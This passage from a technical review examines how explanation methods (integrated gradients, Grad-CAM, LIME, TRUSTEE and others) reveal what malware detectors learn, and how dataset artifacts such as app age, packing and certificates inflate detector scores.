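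They present this as an "unusual but highly-effective" feature. But it is the same kind of clue as QQSV, the byte pattern that Mohammed and Zhang classified as an artifact because it occurred with traces of Microsoft's build tools. Having a Rich header doesn't make a program less harmful, and the checksum doesn't affect whether a program is harmful either. An analyst recognises both features, but that doesn't make them signs of harmful behaviour. The runs of instructions, which come closest to describing what a program does, weren't among the features that mattered to the final verdicts.

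Coull and Gardner say that their results "stand in stark contrast" to those for MalConv, whose features seemed mostly meaningless, and they credit the network's depth and the amount of training data. A FireEye slide presentation (2019) says more cautiously that the results "partly" contradict the earlier ones. The two studies used different networks, training data, input lengths and baselines, so we can't tell from them which of these caused the results to differ. The baseline could explain some of the difference. When the baselines are real programs, header bytes that are the same in every program get no attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

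Training also affects where a network looks. Coull and Gardner trained three versions of theirs. In malicious files, the version trained on the fewest programs (7.3 million) responded most strongly at the start of the file, where the headers are. A second version, trained on 15.6 million programs, and a third that also used dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, responded to places further along. Yet detection got worse, with F1 scores of 0.943, 0.919 and 0.869. Moving attention away from the headers evidently doesn't guarantee a better detector. (Half of the smaller training set was malware, as in the test set, compared with 20% of the larger one. This may explain part of the smaller version's advantage.)

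### How much relevance falls on unused space?

Perasso and colleagues tried to quantify such observations. They ran integrated gradients, with 50 points and an empty-file baseline, on 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. They tested MalConv and a network with Coull and Gardner's deeper design. Both were trained on EMBER, so this comparison removes the difference in training data.

For each region $R$ of the file, they computed

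$$\text{share}_R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{\lVert \text{IG}_R(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \text{IG}(x) \rVert^2},$$

where $X$ is the set of files. In words, they squared all the attributions in a file, calculated how much of the total fell within the region, and averaged the result over the files. The last column below is whatever the four measured regions leave over:

| Network and files | Code | Unused bytes | DOS header | Appended data | Everything else |
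|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Deeper network, benign | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Deeper network, malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.31 |

Code gets about half the relevance in every row. Surprisingly, unused bytes in benign files get 0.26 of the relevance for MalConv and 0.41 for the deeper network.

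Perasso and colleagues then gave each network a single score, the code's share of relevance minus the shares of the DOS header, the unused bytes and the appended data. They report 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for the deeper network, but their table gives 0.291 and 0.232. MalConv scores higher either way, and the discrepancy matters less than the difference between malicious and benign files, which the averaging hides. The deeper network scores 0.41 on malicious files and only 0.05 on benign ones, where unused bytes get almost as much relevance as code.

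The deeper network gave unused bytes more relevance than MalConv did, which counts against the idea that depth alone leads to meaningful features. This doesn't refute Coull and Gardner, who trained on far more programs and looked at individual features.

They also seem to contradict Demetrio and colleagues. Perasso and colleagues didn't measure the PE and optional headers separately, but these headers are part of "everything else", which gets 0.33 on malicious files. So the headers can't outweigh the code in those files, at least on average.

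The two studies calculate relevance differently, which may explain the conflict. Demetrio and colleagues added up the attributions in each region with their signs, so if some of the code counts towards "malicious" and some towards "benign", much of its total cancels out. The other study squared the attributions, which prevents cancellation but favours relevance concentrated in a few places. One byte with an attribution of 10 gets the same share as a hundred bytes with an attribution of 1 each, even though the hundred bytes contribute ten times as much to the score. A share of one half therefore doesn't mean that the code accounts for half of the score.

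The shares also don't account for the size of each region. Code fills much of a typical program, so it would get a large share even if a network spread its relevance evenly over the file. Unused space is usually tiny, at most 511 bytes per section with the common 512-byte alignment. Adjusting for size would therefore probably make the code's share look less reassuring and the unused bytes' share look worse.

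However, all 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The amount of unused space in a program depends on the alignment settings its developer chose, so the gap between benign and malicious files may only reflect how Microsoft builds Windows. The networks had already been trained on EMBER, so this sample can't have affected what they learned, but the benign rows describe Microsoft's files rather than harmless software in general.

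The baseline matters here too. Unused bytes are usually zeros, and zeros can have relevance only because the comparison is with an empty file. A more direct test would be to build the same program with several alignment settings and see whether its score changes. If the score stayed the same, the large share of relevance assigned to unused bytes would be weak evidence of how the network distinguishes programs.

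Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so both networks usually stopped reading before they reached any appended data. The zeros for that data are therefore not evidence of what the networks have learned.

### Programs drawn as pictures

For networks that read a program as a grey-scale picture, the most common gradient method is Grad-CAM. An image network turns the picture into a stack of coarse maps, each of which shows where some pattern occurs. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th map in the last filter layer and $y$ is the score of the predicted class, Grad-CAM computes

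$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k a_k A^k\Bigr).$$

The weight $a_k$ is the average gradient over the $Z$ cells of the map, and $H$ is the heatmap. Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one backward pass, but its heatmap has only as many cells as the last layer's maps.

The method also works on networks that read bytes in sequence. *SeqNet* (2022) describes one such network and averages its heatmaps over a whole validation set. The average was highest at the start of the files and, to a lesser extent, at the end. The paper attributes this to the PE header containing information about the whole file. That is plausible, but averaging exaggerates the effect. Every file has its header at the start, so averaging preserves peaks there but flattens peaks in the code, which fall in different places in different files.

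Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, both dated June 2026, analyzed images of programs section by section. In *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) trained the image network ResNet-18 on 10,010 Windows and Linux programs to distinguish twelve kinds of malware and two kinds of benign file. Its accuracy was 99.93%. De Jonge then applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and traced each heatmap to the program's named sections.

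For Windows programs, all three methods assigned the most importance to .rdata, .data and .eh_frame. The .rdata section holds constants and text, such as ransom notes, so it could well reveal what kind of malware a program is. The .eh_frame section holds error-handling tables that the compiler generates. GNU compilers produce this section but Microsoft's don't, so De Jonge suspects that the network narrowed down the malware family by recognising the build tools.

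To check whether these sections mattered, de Jonge blacked out the highest-ranked ones for each family. Blacking out three sections lowered accuracy to below 50% for all three methods, a larger drop than blacking out random sections caused. Filling the sections with random noise gave similar results. This is good evidence that the top sections matter as a group, but it doesn't show that .eh_frame matters on its own, because de Jonge didn't cover .eh_frame alone.

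The attention scores are rough. The last layer's maps have only seven rows, so in a 20-kilobyte program each row covers about 3 kilobytes. GNU tools often place .eh_frame right after .rdata, so some of the attention assigned to .eh_frame may belong to .rdata. In Linux programs, Grad-CAM gave .bss an attention score of 0.53, close to the highest score of 0.57. But .bss reserves memory for the running program and normally takes up no space in the file, so the score must belong to other bytes.

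In *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rietveldt (2026) used a synthetic collection with the same fourteen classes and eleven packers, and trained a separate network for each packer and one for unpacked files. Heatmaps from early tests showed that the networks concentrated on debug sections. This was a dataset artifact, since real malware often lacks those sections, so Rietveldt left them out of the final collection.

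Six of the packers compressed or encrypted only the code and left the other sections alone. On these files, ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that masks parts of the picture instead of using gradients, still showed a lot of attention on the code. Rietveldt then covered the code with random noise, and for comparison covered randomly chosen areas of the same size. The table gives the average F1 score over all classes:

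| Files | Code covered | Random area of that size | Data covered | Random area of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Code encrypted | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Code compressed | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Covering compressed code made no difference, but covering the data did more damage than it had in unpacked files. Rietveldt concludes that the networks had come to rely on the data sections instead, and that high attention on a region doesn't prove the network needs it.

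The second point is right in general, but this experiment doesn't quite establish it. Compressed code already looks like noise, so covering it with noise hardly changes the image. A network that relied on the size and position of the noisy area would also have scored 1.00, and ScoreCAM's highlighting of that area would then have been correct. Rietveldt acknowledges that networks trained on compressed files may cope better with noise. Repeating the test with black pixels would help separate the two explanations.

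When the packer encrypted every file with the same key, covering the code lowered the score to 0.95 or 0.88, depending on the type of encryption. With random keys, the score stayed at 0.98. Rietveldt infers that the networks had learned the fixed keys. They could instead have learned the encrypted patterns directly, because a fixed key always turns the same code at the same position into the same bytes.

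The PE header, though prominent in the studies of MalConv, hardly mattered here, because covering it left the F1 score at 1.00 for every packer. The picture networks had a different task, and resizing the pictures may have blurred such a small region, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier findings. But it means the MalConv studies are not enough to conclude that neural networks in general rely on headers.

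The picture networks did depend on the layout of the file. The network trained on unpacked programs still scored about 0.69 on files with encrypted code, but no more than 0.15 on files from packers that rearrange the whole program, such as UPX. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025) also studied picture networks, using occlusion maps and HiResCAM, another variant of Grad-CAM. According to Rietveldt, they found that a network can keep its accuracy on UPX-packed files by relying more on the overlay, which the packer leaves readable.

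## How much of what detectors learn comes from the way the dataset was assembled?

An attribution can show that a detector relied on some part of a file, but not why that part was informative. Malicious and benign files may really differ there, or the difference may come from how the two classes were collected. To separate these explanations, researchers have changed the age of the Android apps or the packing of the Windows programs in a dataset, retrained the detector and checked what it relied on. Both times, the most important features changed with the dataset. In the most lopsided datasets, detectors relied more on differences created by the collection than on everything else they had learned.

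### Meaningful and meaningless features in one detector

While comparing explanation methods on four security systems, Warnecke and colleagues found features in the data for all four that contributed strongly to the predictions but had nothing to do with security.

One system was their copy of the neural network for PDF malware from the LEMNA study. They used integrated gradients to find the features that mattered most for each class, and counted how many documents had them:

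| Feature | Verdict it supported | Benign files with it | Malicious files with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | Benign | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| JavaScript | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Actions | Malicious | 16.4% | 73.8% |
| Trailer sections | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average position of pages | Malicious | 100% | 100% |

JavaScript is a sensible clue, although an attacker could get around it by hiding the script or not using one. Fonts are a more doubtful clue, because most of the malicious documents apparently had no readable text. That reflects how attackers made these particular files and has little to do with harm. Adding a page of text would remove the difference.

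Warnecke and colleagues call the number of trailer sections an artifact of the dataset, but the explanation method may have produced much of its relevance. The network received only on/off features, and the one in the last row of the table is on in every document, so it can't help to separate the classes. It probably got its relevance because integrated gradients compared each document with a baseline in which every feature was off. The same comparison may have raised the relevance of the trailer sections, which nearly all documents have. A meaningless feature can therefore rank near the top of an explanation because of the explanation method instead of the dataset.

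Another of the four systems, a neural network trained on the Drebin collection of Android apps, had learned something about both malware and the collection. In malicious apps, it gave high relevance to the permission to send text messages, the permission to read the phone's state, and a function that looks up the SIM card's country. For benign verdicts, it often relied on the touchscreen, the launcher entry and internet access, which are also common in malware.

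The separate Android network that picked out GoldDream's code for intercepting messages gave similar results for two other malware families, where the relevant instructions belonged to exploits and to routines that install the malware permanently. These instructions seem more closely tied to malicious behavior than the touchscreen does, but the network had learned from a collection of only 2,123 apps.

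These findings come from reading explanations of detectors trained on fixed datasets. Warnecke and colleagues didn't remove the suspected artifacts and retrain the detectors, so their results can't show how much of the detectors' accuracy depended on those artifacts.

### What test scores could show

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) had already measured the effect of dataset assembly without using explanations. They gathered 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which was their estimate of the real-world share. They then evaluated two published detectors, Drebin's linear model and MaMaDroid, while varying how they chose the training and test apps. MaMaDroid is a random forest whose features describe which system functions call which others.

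| Choice of apps | Drebin's F1 score | MaMaDroid's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split makes the test easy because malware comes in families of similar programs. For almost every malicious test app, the training set contains another app from the same family. It also contains families that didn't exist yet when older test apps came out. In use, a detector has to deal with families it has never seen.

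In the middle row, the malicious test apps are newer than the malicious training apps, as they should be, but the benign apps come from a different period. MaMaDroid scores twice as high as in the realistic test. Pendlebury and colleagues suspected that detectors in this situation learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, a function that Android introduced after the malware was written would occur only in benign apps.

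The share of malware in the test set also affects the score. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 score rises to 0.89 even though it is no better at telling malicious apps from benign ones. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 instead of 0.32 on apps newer than its training data. Its original evaluation used 86% malware and reported scores of up to 0.99.

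Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, malicious and benign apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. They also proposed a measure of how well a detector holds up over $N$ test periods:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + s_3 + \cdots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right).$$

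Here $s_k$ is the score, such as F1, in period $k$, so AUT is roughly the average score over time, with the first and last periods counting half as much. Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. With random splits, the neural network and Drebin had looked about equally good. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

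A detector's score may fall because the detector relied on an artifact, or because it learned real behaviour that newer malware no longer shows. The drop in score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

### Old malware and new harmless apps

Liu and colleagues used explanations to find out what detectors learn when malware and benign apps differ in age. They list six published studies that made the mistake of pairing older malware with newer benign apps. One combined malware from 2011 to 2017 with benign apps from 2020 and reported an accuracy of 99.5%.

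They took 165,000 apps from AndroZoo, including 3,000 malicious ones for each year from 2010 to 2020, and retrained three kinds of detector that come with explanations. Drebin's weights explain its verdicts directly. XMal is a neural network that assigns an attention weight to each of 154 permissions and API calls. The third kind pairs ordinary classifiers with LIME. Each training set had equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. For Drebin the results were:

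| Malicious apps from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.39% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.63% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.35% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.27% |

Taking the malware and benign apps from different periods cut the error rate from 5–8% to less than 1%. When the malware was old and the benign apps were new, the other detectors were right 98.1% to 98.7% of the time.

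The explanations named several features that reveal an app's age. The table shows which verdict each one supported in Drebin, with its average weight for apps of that class:

| Feature | Change in Android | New malware, old benign apps | Old malware, new benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's component for showing ads | Added in 2013 | Malicious (0.59) | Benign (0.92) |
| Permission to read external storage | Added in 2012 | Malicious (1.13) | Benign (0.54) |
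| getDeviceId, which reads the phone's identifier | Deprecated in 2017 | Benign (0.05) | Malicious (0.44) |
| HttpPost, which sends data to a website | Removed in 2015 | Benign (0.10) | Malicious (0.38) |

Every one of these features indicated the opposite class when the age gap was reversed. This is unsurprising for the ad component, which few analysts would take as a sign of either class. The result for getDeviceId is more worrying. Spyware has an obvious use for a phone's identifier, and Drebin's designers had listed the call as suspicious. With old malware in the collection, it looked like a learned concept. An analyst who saw only that detector would probably have accepted it, so the expert test alone can't rule out this kind of artifact.

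Liu and colleagues also counted how often time-related features appeared among an app's ten most important features. In their clearest result, 14% of the 9,000 malicious apps from 2018 to 2020 had a newly added Android feature in their top ten when the benign apps came from the same years, compared with 93% when the benign apps came from 2010 to 2012. The malicious apps were the same both times, so the difference must come from the benign apps.

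The evidence from removed and deprecated features is weaker than the study suggests. These features were in the top ten for 84% of malicious apps when the malware was old and the benign apps were new, but also for 83% when both classes covered all eleven years and 90% when both came from 2018 to 2020. Deprecated functions apparently pointed to malware even without an age gap, perhaps because malware authors reuse old code. In LIME's results for a neural network, removed features are little help in explaining how it separated the classes, because they were in the top ten for 78% of malicious apps and 77% of benign ones. Newly added features did differ, appearing in the top ten for 1% of malicious apps and 82% of benign ones.

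The strongest result came from a test that didn't use explanations, and it showed that an app's age overrode whatever the detectors had learned about malicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues took the version of Drebin trained on old malware and new benign apps, and tested it on new malware and old benign apps. Accuracy fell from 99% to 14%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector caught only 5% of the malware and, as its other scores imply, flagged about 77% of the benign apps. The opposite swap gave an accuracy of 10%.

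A gap of six years or more is extreme, and some published studies had much smaller ones. But the effect seems to be gradual. When Liu and colleagues used only malware from 2010 and took benign apps from later and later years, the scores tended to rise with the gap.

Deleting the features that Android's documentation marks as new or removed probably wouldn't solve the problem. When Drebin was trained on malware from 2010 and benign apps from 2020, only three of its ten most important benign features were listed there as new. The other seven also mattered only when the benign apps were recent. XMal had the same problem, even though it uses a much shorter list of 154 features. Apps from different years evidently differ in so many ways that the only reliable remedy is to collect malware and benign apps from the same period.

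### Imitating a whole detector with a decision tree

Mohammed and Zhang studied Windows programs and varied packing instead of age. They explained their detectors with TRUSTEE, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues built for network traffic classifiers in *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022). LIME fits a simple model around one input, whereas TRUSTEE fits a decision tree to a detector's predictions on a whole dataset. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions about the features, so a person can read a small one.

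TRUSTEE builds the tree as follows:

1. Record the detector's verdict on every training example. The tree will learn these verdicts, not the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample, train a tree on part of it and test the tree on the rest.
3. Find the examples where the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the data again so that later trees pay more attention to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, keep the tree with the highest fidelity, and cut it down to the branches that handle the most examples.
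5. Repeat the whole process several times and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity here is an F1 score computed with the detector's predictions as the correct answers. Jacobs and colleagues recommend starting with 50 rounds of the inner loop, 10 of the outer loop, samples of 30% of the data, and 10 branches.

In one example, TRUSTEE used a decision tree that looked at only three bytes to reproduce all the verdicts of a neural network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from ordinary traffic. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with a type of header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked. The same byte position therefore held different information in the two classes, and none of that information was related to encryption.

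Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings so that the tree would misclassify every recording, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The missing header had also shifted many other bytes, which the network could use, so its score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree's perfect fidelity meant only that it matched the network's answers on the original data, not that the network depended on the bytes in the tree.

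Another example is an intrusion detector trained on a popular public dataset in which the attacks came from machines outside the monitored network and the harmless traffic came from machines inside it. A counter that drops by one each time a router forwards a packet was enough to separate much of the traffic. Jacobs and colleagues removed the counter and other prominent features, retraining the detector until it had only one optional header field left, and it still scored 0.990. As with the Android apps, the difference in origin affected too many features to remove one by one.

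### Changing the share of packed programs

Mohammed and Zhang used the collection of Windows programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had assembled to study packing. Their main detector was TabNet, a neural network for tables of numbers, which received 56,526 features per file. They built six mixes, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many benign ones. The share of benign files that were packed rose in steps of 20 percentage points, from 0% in the first mix to 100% in the sixth. For each mix, they trained five detectors on different samples and ran TRUSTEE on each detector.

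In the first mix, where packing separated the classes perfectly, the most important feature was usually QQSV, the pattern that a Microsoft compiler leaves in machine code. It occurred in 69% of the unpacked benign files and about 8% of the packed malicious ones, since packing hides the code. In four of the five runs, its importance, meaning its share of the tree's total ability to separate the verdicts, was between 0.43 and 0.53.

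Once 20% of the benign files were packed, bytes from digital certificates took the top position. One frequent sequence is part of the standard code that marks a certificate as valid for time-stamping. In the mix with 40% packing, it occurred in 67% of packed benign files, 61% of unpacked benign files and 4% of malicious files. Certificate bytes stayed at or near the top in all later mixes, even when every file was packed. That is possible because developers can sign a program after packing it. (Whether certificates count as artifacts depends on what the detector is for.)

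Mohammed and Zhang conclude that when one artifact becomes less useful, the detector switches to another. Their counts also fit another explanation, that the detector may have used both QQSV and the time-stamping bytes in every mix. In the first mix, a rule that calls a file benign if it contains QQSV would be right about 80% of the time. The same rule with the time-stamping bytes would be right about 79% of the time, judging by how common they are among unpacked benign files in the later mix. A decision tree puts the feature that best separates the classes at the top, so a tiny difference can decide which feature that is. If the detector did use both, packing some of the benign files would have changed the order of features in the tree more than it changed the detector.

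Across all experiments, they judged 85% to 90% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. They worked with security experts to make this judgement but do not report how often the experts agreed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their own tables. They count sequences of machine instructions as behaviour, and such sequences make up 13 of the 45 features in the three mixes for which they list the top three features of every run. That is 29%, or 19% when weighted by importance. The complete lists were longer and may have contained a smaller share of these sequences.

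Another reason for caution is that none of the mixes contained unpacked malware, so every unpacked program was benign. This restriction came from the collection. Aghakhani and colleagues had found 5,752 malicious files that seemed unpacked, but they discarded them all after examining 20 by hand and finding unpacking code in 18. As a result, Mohammed and Zhang couldn't test whether their detectors would recognise malware whose code is visible, or whether QQSV would make such a file look harmless.

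The study also doesn't report how well the trees imitated the detectors, although high fidelity is the main reason to use TRUSTEE. Jacobs and colleagues reported fidelity of 0.99 or 1.00 in every case. Mohammed and Zhang ran fewer rounds of the inner loop (20 instead of 50) and drew smaller samples (10% instead of 30%), each about 880 files. With so few files and more than 56,000 features, many different trees may fit about equally well.

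Low fidelity would explain Mohammed and Zhang's strange results on EMBER. They trained an XGBoost detector, made of 500 small decision trees, that was more than 95% accurate. In one run, TRUSTEE gave an importance of 1.0 to a single measure of how random the bytes look. In another, it gave 1.0 to GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. An importance of 1.0 means that the tree TRUSTEE built to imitate the detector used no other feature. Mohammed and Zhang infer that the detector itself relied almost entirely on one feature at a time.

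A decision tree that checks only whether a program imports GetDC can divide the files into just two groups. It could match an accurate detector only if nearly all files of one class imported the function and nearly all files of the other class didn't, which seems unlikely. The tree was probably a poor imitation of the detector, but readers can't tell without a fidelity figure.

Mohammed and Zhang also used XGBoost on the six mixes to check whether another kind of model would rely on the same features. For the first mix, QQSV, the top features and importances in all five runs match TabNet's to the third decimal place. Two different models wouldn't produce identical figures, so someone probably copied the wrong rows into the table. The figures for the other five mixes differ from TabNet's, and certificate bytes are again prominent. This is some evidence that the two models rely on the same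 features, except on QQSV, where the comparison can't be used.

### Testing the effect of packing directly

Aghakhani and colleagues measured how packing in the training data affects classifiers' verdicts. They reported results mainly for random forests but saw similar patterns with other models, including MalConv.

A detector trained on unpacked benign and packed malicious files wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign files and 23.4% of packed benign ones. The much higher rate for packed files shows that the detector treated packing as a sign of malware. But packing was only part of what it learned, even from this badly unbalanced collection. A detector that had learned nothing else would have flagged nearly all of the packed benign files, and this one let about three quarters of them through.

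The result was much worse when the team packed the files themselves, using the same nine packers for malicious training files and benign test files. With no packed benign files in training, the detector flagged 99.8% of the packed benign test files as malicious. In this setup, it could recognise the marks of particular packers. This is very easy to do, as a classifier trained only to name the packer was right more than 99.9% of the time.

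They confirmed this with a swap much like the one for Android apps. They packed the benign training files with four of the packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then reversed the assignment in the test set. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on which packers went with which class. The detectors had learned to call anything from one group of packers benign and anything from the other malicious.

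Adding packed benign files to the training set cut the false positive rate on packed files from 99.8% to 16% in the collection with nine packers. However, the training set also needs unpacked benign files. In the original collection, the false positive rate on unpacked files rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as packed files replaced unpacked ones in training.

Balancing the packers strengthened another artifact. Some programs carry archives in Microsoft's cabinet format, and most packers leave the headers of these archives readable. In the original collection, 6,717 benign programs and 1,269 malicious ones had such headers, a ratio of about 5 to 1. After the team packed every program with each of the nine packers that worked on it, the numbers were 28,765 and 2,428, or about 12 to 1. Bytes from these headers became the most important features in tests on packers that the detector hadn't seen in training.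 One of those packers, tElock, packed only 181 benign programs with cabinet headers, so most of its files lacked this clue. The detector wrongly flagged 44% of the benign programs packed with tElock.

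## How reliable are the explanations themselves?

Much of the evidence so far consists of attributions, and different attribution methods often disagree. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three attribution methods to explain one verdict of VulDeePecker, the network that looks for security flaws in source code. A call to wcscpy, which copies text, counted towards the verdict in one explanation, against it in another, and hardly at all in the third.

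The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. BOOT's weight in the toy Android detector ranged from 0 to 0.6, and each value correctly measured something slightly different. But an analyst who sees only one explanation doesn't know how much of it comes from the detector and how much from the method.

### Six methods on four networks

Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods. LIME, kernel SHAP and LEMNA are black-box, while the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are white-box.

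LRP starts from the network's output score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. If neuron $i$ sends the signal $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, its relevance is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \epsilon}\; r_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, if a neuron with relevance 0.8 receives 0.3 from one input and 0.1 from another, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the little that $\epsilon$ absorbs.

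The team applied the methods to four networks whose artifacts are described in earlier sections. Drebin+ reads the strings of Android apps, Mimicus+ reads 135 features of PDF files, DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, and VulDeePecker reads source code.

### Removing the most relevant features

If an explanation has found the features that matter, removing them should lower the score of the predicted class. Warnecke and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy:

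$$\text{DA}_k(x, f_N) = f_N(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c,$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the $k$ features with the highest relevance and $c$ is the class that the network originally predicted. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, removing a feature meant setting it to zero. For DAMD, they replaced the instruction with one that does nothing. They then plotted the average score against $k$ and measured the area under the curve. A small area means that the score fell quickly, so lower is better.

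The table gives averages over the four networks:

| Method | Area after removal (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Overlap between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.07 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.318 | 0.2 s |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.01 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.306 | 175 s |
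| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.314 | 15 s |

Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods rank better on every criterion. This slightly overstates their results, because LIME has a smaller (better) area than the plain gradient. On VulDeePecker, LIME also matched integrated gradients (0.571 and 0.574).

Most of the white-box advantage comes from DAMD. There, integrated gradients and LRP had areas of about 0.5, while every other method had an area above 0.85. An area that high means that removing the features a method picked hardly changed the score. LIME had only 500 altered copies to work with, and some of these apps contain 520,000 instructions. On the PDF network, which has far fewer features, the areas were 0.257 for LIME and 0.206 for integrated gradients.

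The LEMNA paper reported that LIME did no better than random selection on PDF malware and that LEMNA beat LIME in every test. Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt the same kind of PDF network and gave both methods 500 copies, as the LEMNA paper had, but LEMNA's area was 0.405, clearly worse than LIME's. The two studies removed features in different ways, which may explain some of the reversal, but LEMNA's advantage evidently depends on details of the test.

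The sparsity column measures how many features have little relevance. The team scaled the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, drew up their distribution $h$, and computed the share of values close to zero,

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx.$$

The table shows the area under this curve as $r$ goes from 0 to 1. Small differences in this area can mean large differences in practice. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, LRP assigned a relevance above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. However, a method that put all its relevance on one meaningless feature would get an excellent sparsity score, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of fidelity.

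### Repeated runs

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA randomly alter copies of a file, so two runs on the same file can give different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times and measured stability as the share of the ten most relevant features (50 for DAMD) that two runs had in common. LIME averaged 0.318.

Across the networks in that average, LIME's runs shared 39% to 45% of their top features on three, but only 1.7% on DAMD, which is less than one instruction out of 50. An explanation that changes almost completely from run to run is useless for finding an artifact in raw instructions.

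White-box methods score a perfect 1 because they make no random choices. This is convenient for an analyst but doesn't show that their explanations are right, since a method that always highlighted the first ten bytes of a file would also score 1.

The measured run times also make LIME look faster than it is, because they leave out its slowest steps, which are creating the altered copies and running the network on them. LEMNA took about an hour for the largest app even without those steps.

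### Harmless apps with empty explanations

Black-box methods can also fail to give any explanation at all. For one benign Android app, the plain gradient highlighted several features, while SHAP gave every feature a relevance of zero. Warnecke and colleagues call a method complete if this never happens. (This is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

For example, the toy Android detector's score is $0.1 + 0.2 \cdot \text{SMS} + 0.6 \cdot \text{SMS} \cdot \text{BOOT}$. A harmless app that starts itself after a reboot and goes online but can't send texts scores 0.1. Switching off BOOT, INTERNET or both leaves the score at 0.1, so LIME gives both features a weight of zero.

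In a sense this is correct. The detector classifies the app as benign because it lacks the permission to send texts, and removing the features it does have can't reveal that. Real detectors have the same imbalance. Removing the few features that make an app look malicious often changes the verdict to benign, but removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious.

Warnecke and colleagues found that black-box methods gave degenerate explanations unless at least about 5% of the altered copies got the opposite verdict. More than 65% of the apps in the Drebin+ data would fail that test. Nearly all of these were benign, as 97% of the malicious apps passed. The study gives three different figures for the share of benign apps that passed, between 24% and 33%, but all three lead to roughly the same conclusion. The 5% threshold is also only a rule of thumb. LIME normally fits the detector's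 scores, not just its verdicts, so it can still learn something from copies whose scores change but whose verdicts stay the same.

The team counts white-box methods as complete by definition, which seems generous. For the harmless toy app, integrated gradients with an all-off baseline would also give every feature zero, because the app and the baseline have the same score. The plain gradient would give 0.8 to SMS, the real reason for the verdict, but only because it assigns a value to a feature that the app doesn't have.

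This is a serious gap for anyone looking for dataset artifacts, because artifacts often mark the benign class. The certificates and compiler patterns in Windows programs, for example, were signs of benign files.

### Near-identical detectors and malware families

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) viewed LIME much more favourably in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*. They tested five black-box methods on Android malware: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE. Anchor searches for a short if-then rule that almost always leads to the same verdict when the app's other features change. LORE fits a small decision tree to variants of the app and extracts a rule from the tree. Both methods' rules can include missing features, such as "doesn't request SEND_SMS", which would help explain the harmless toy app.

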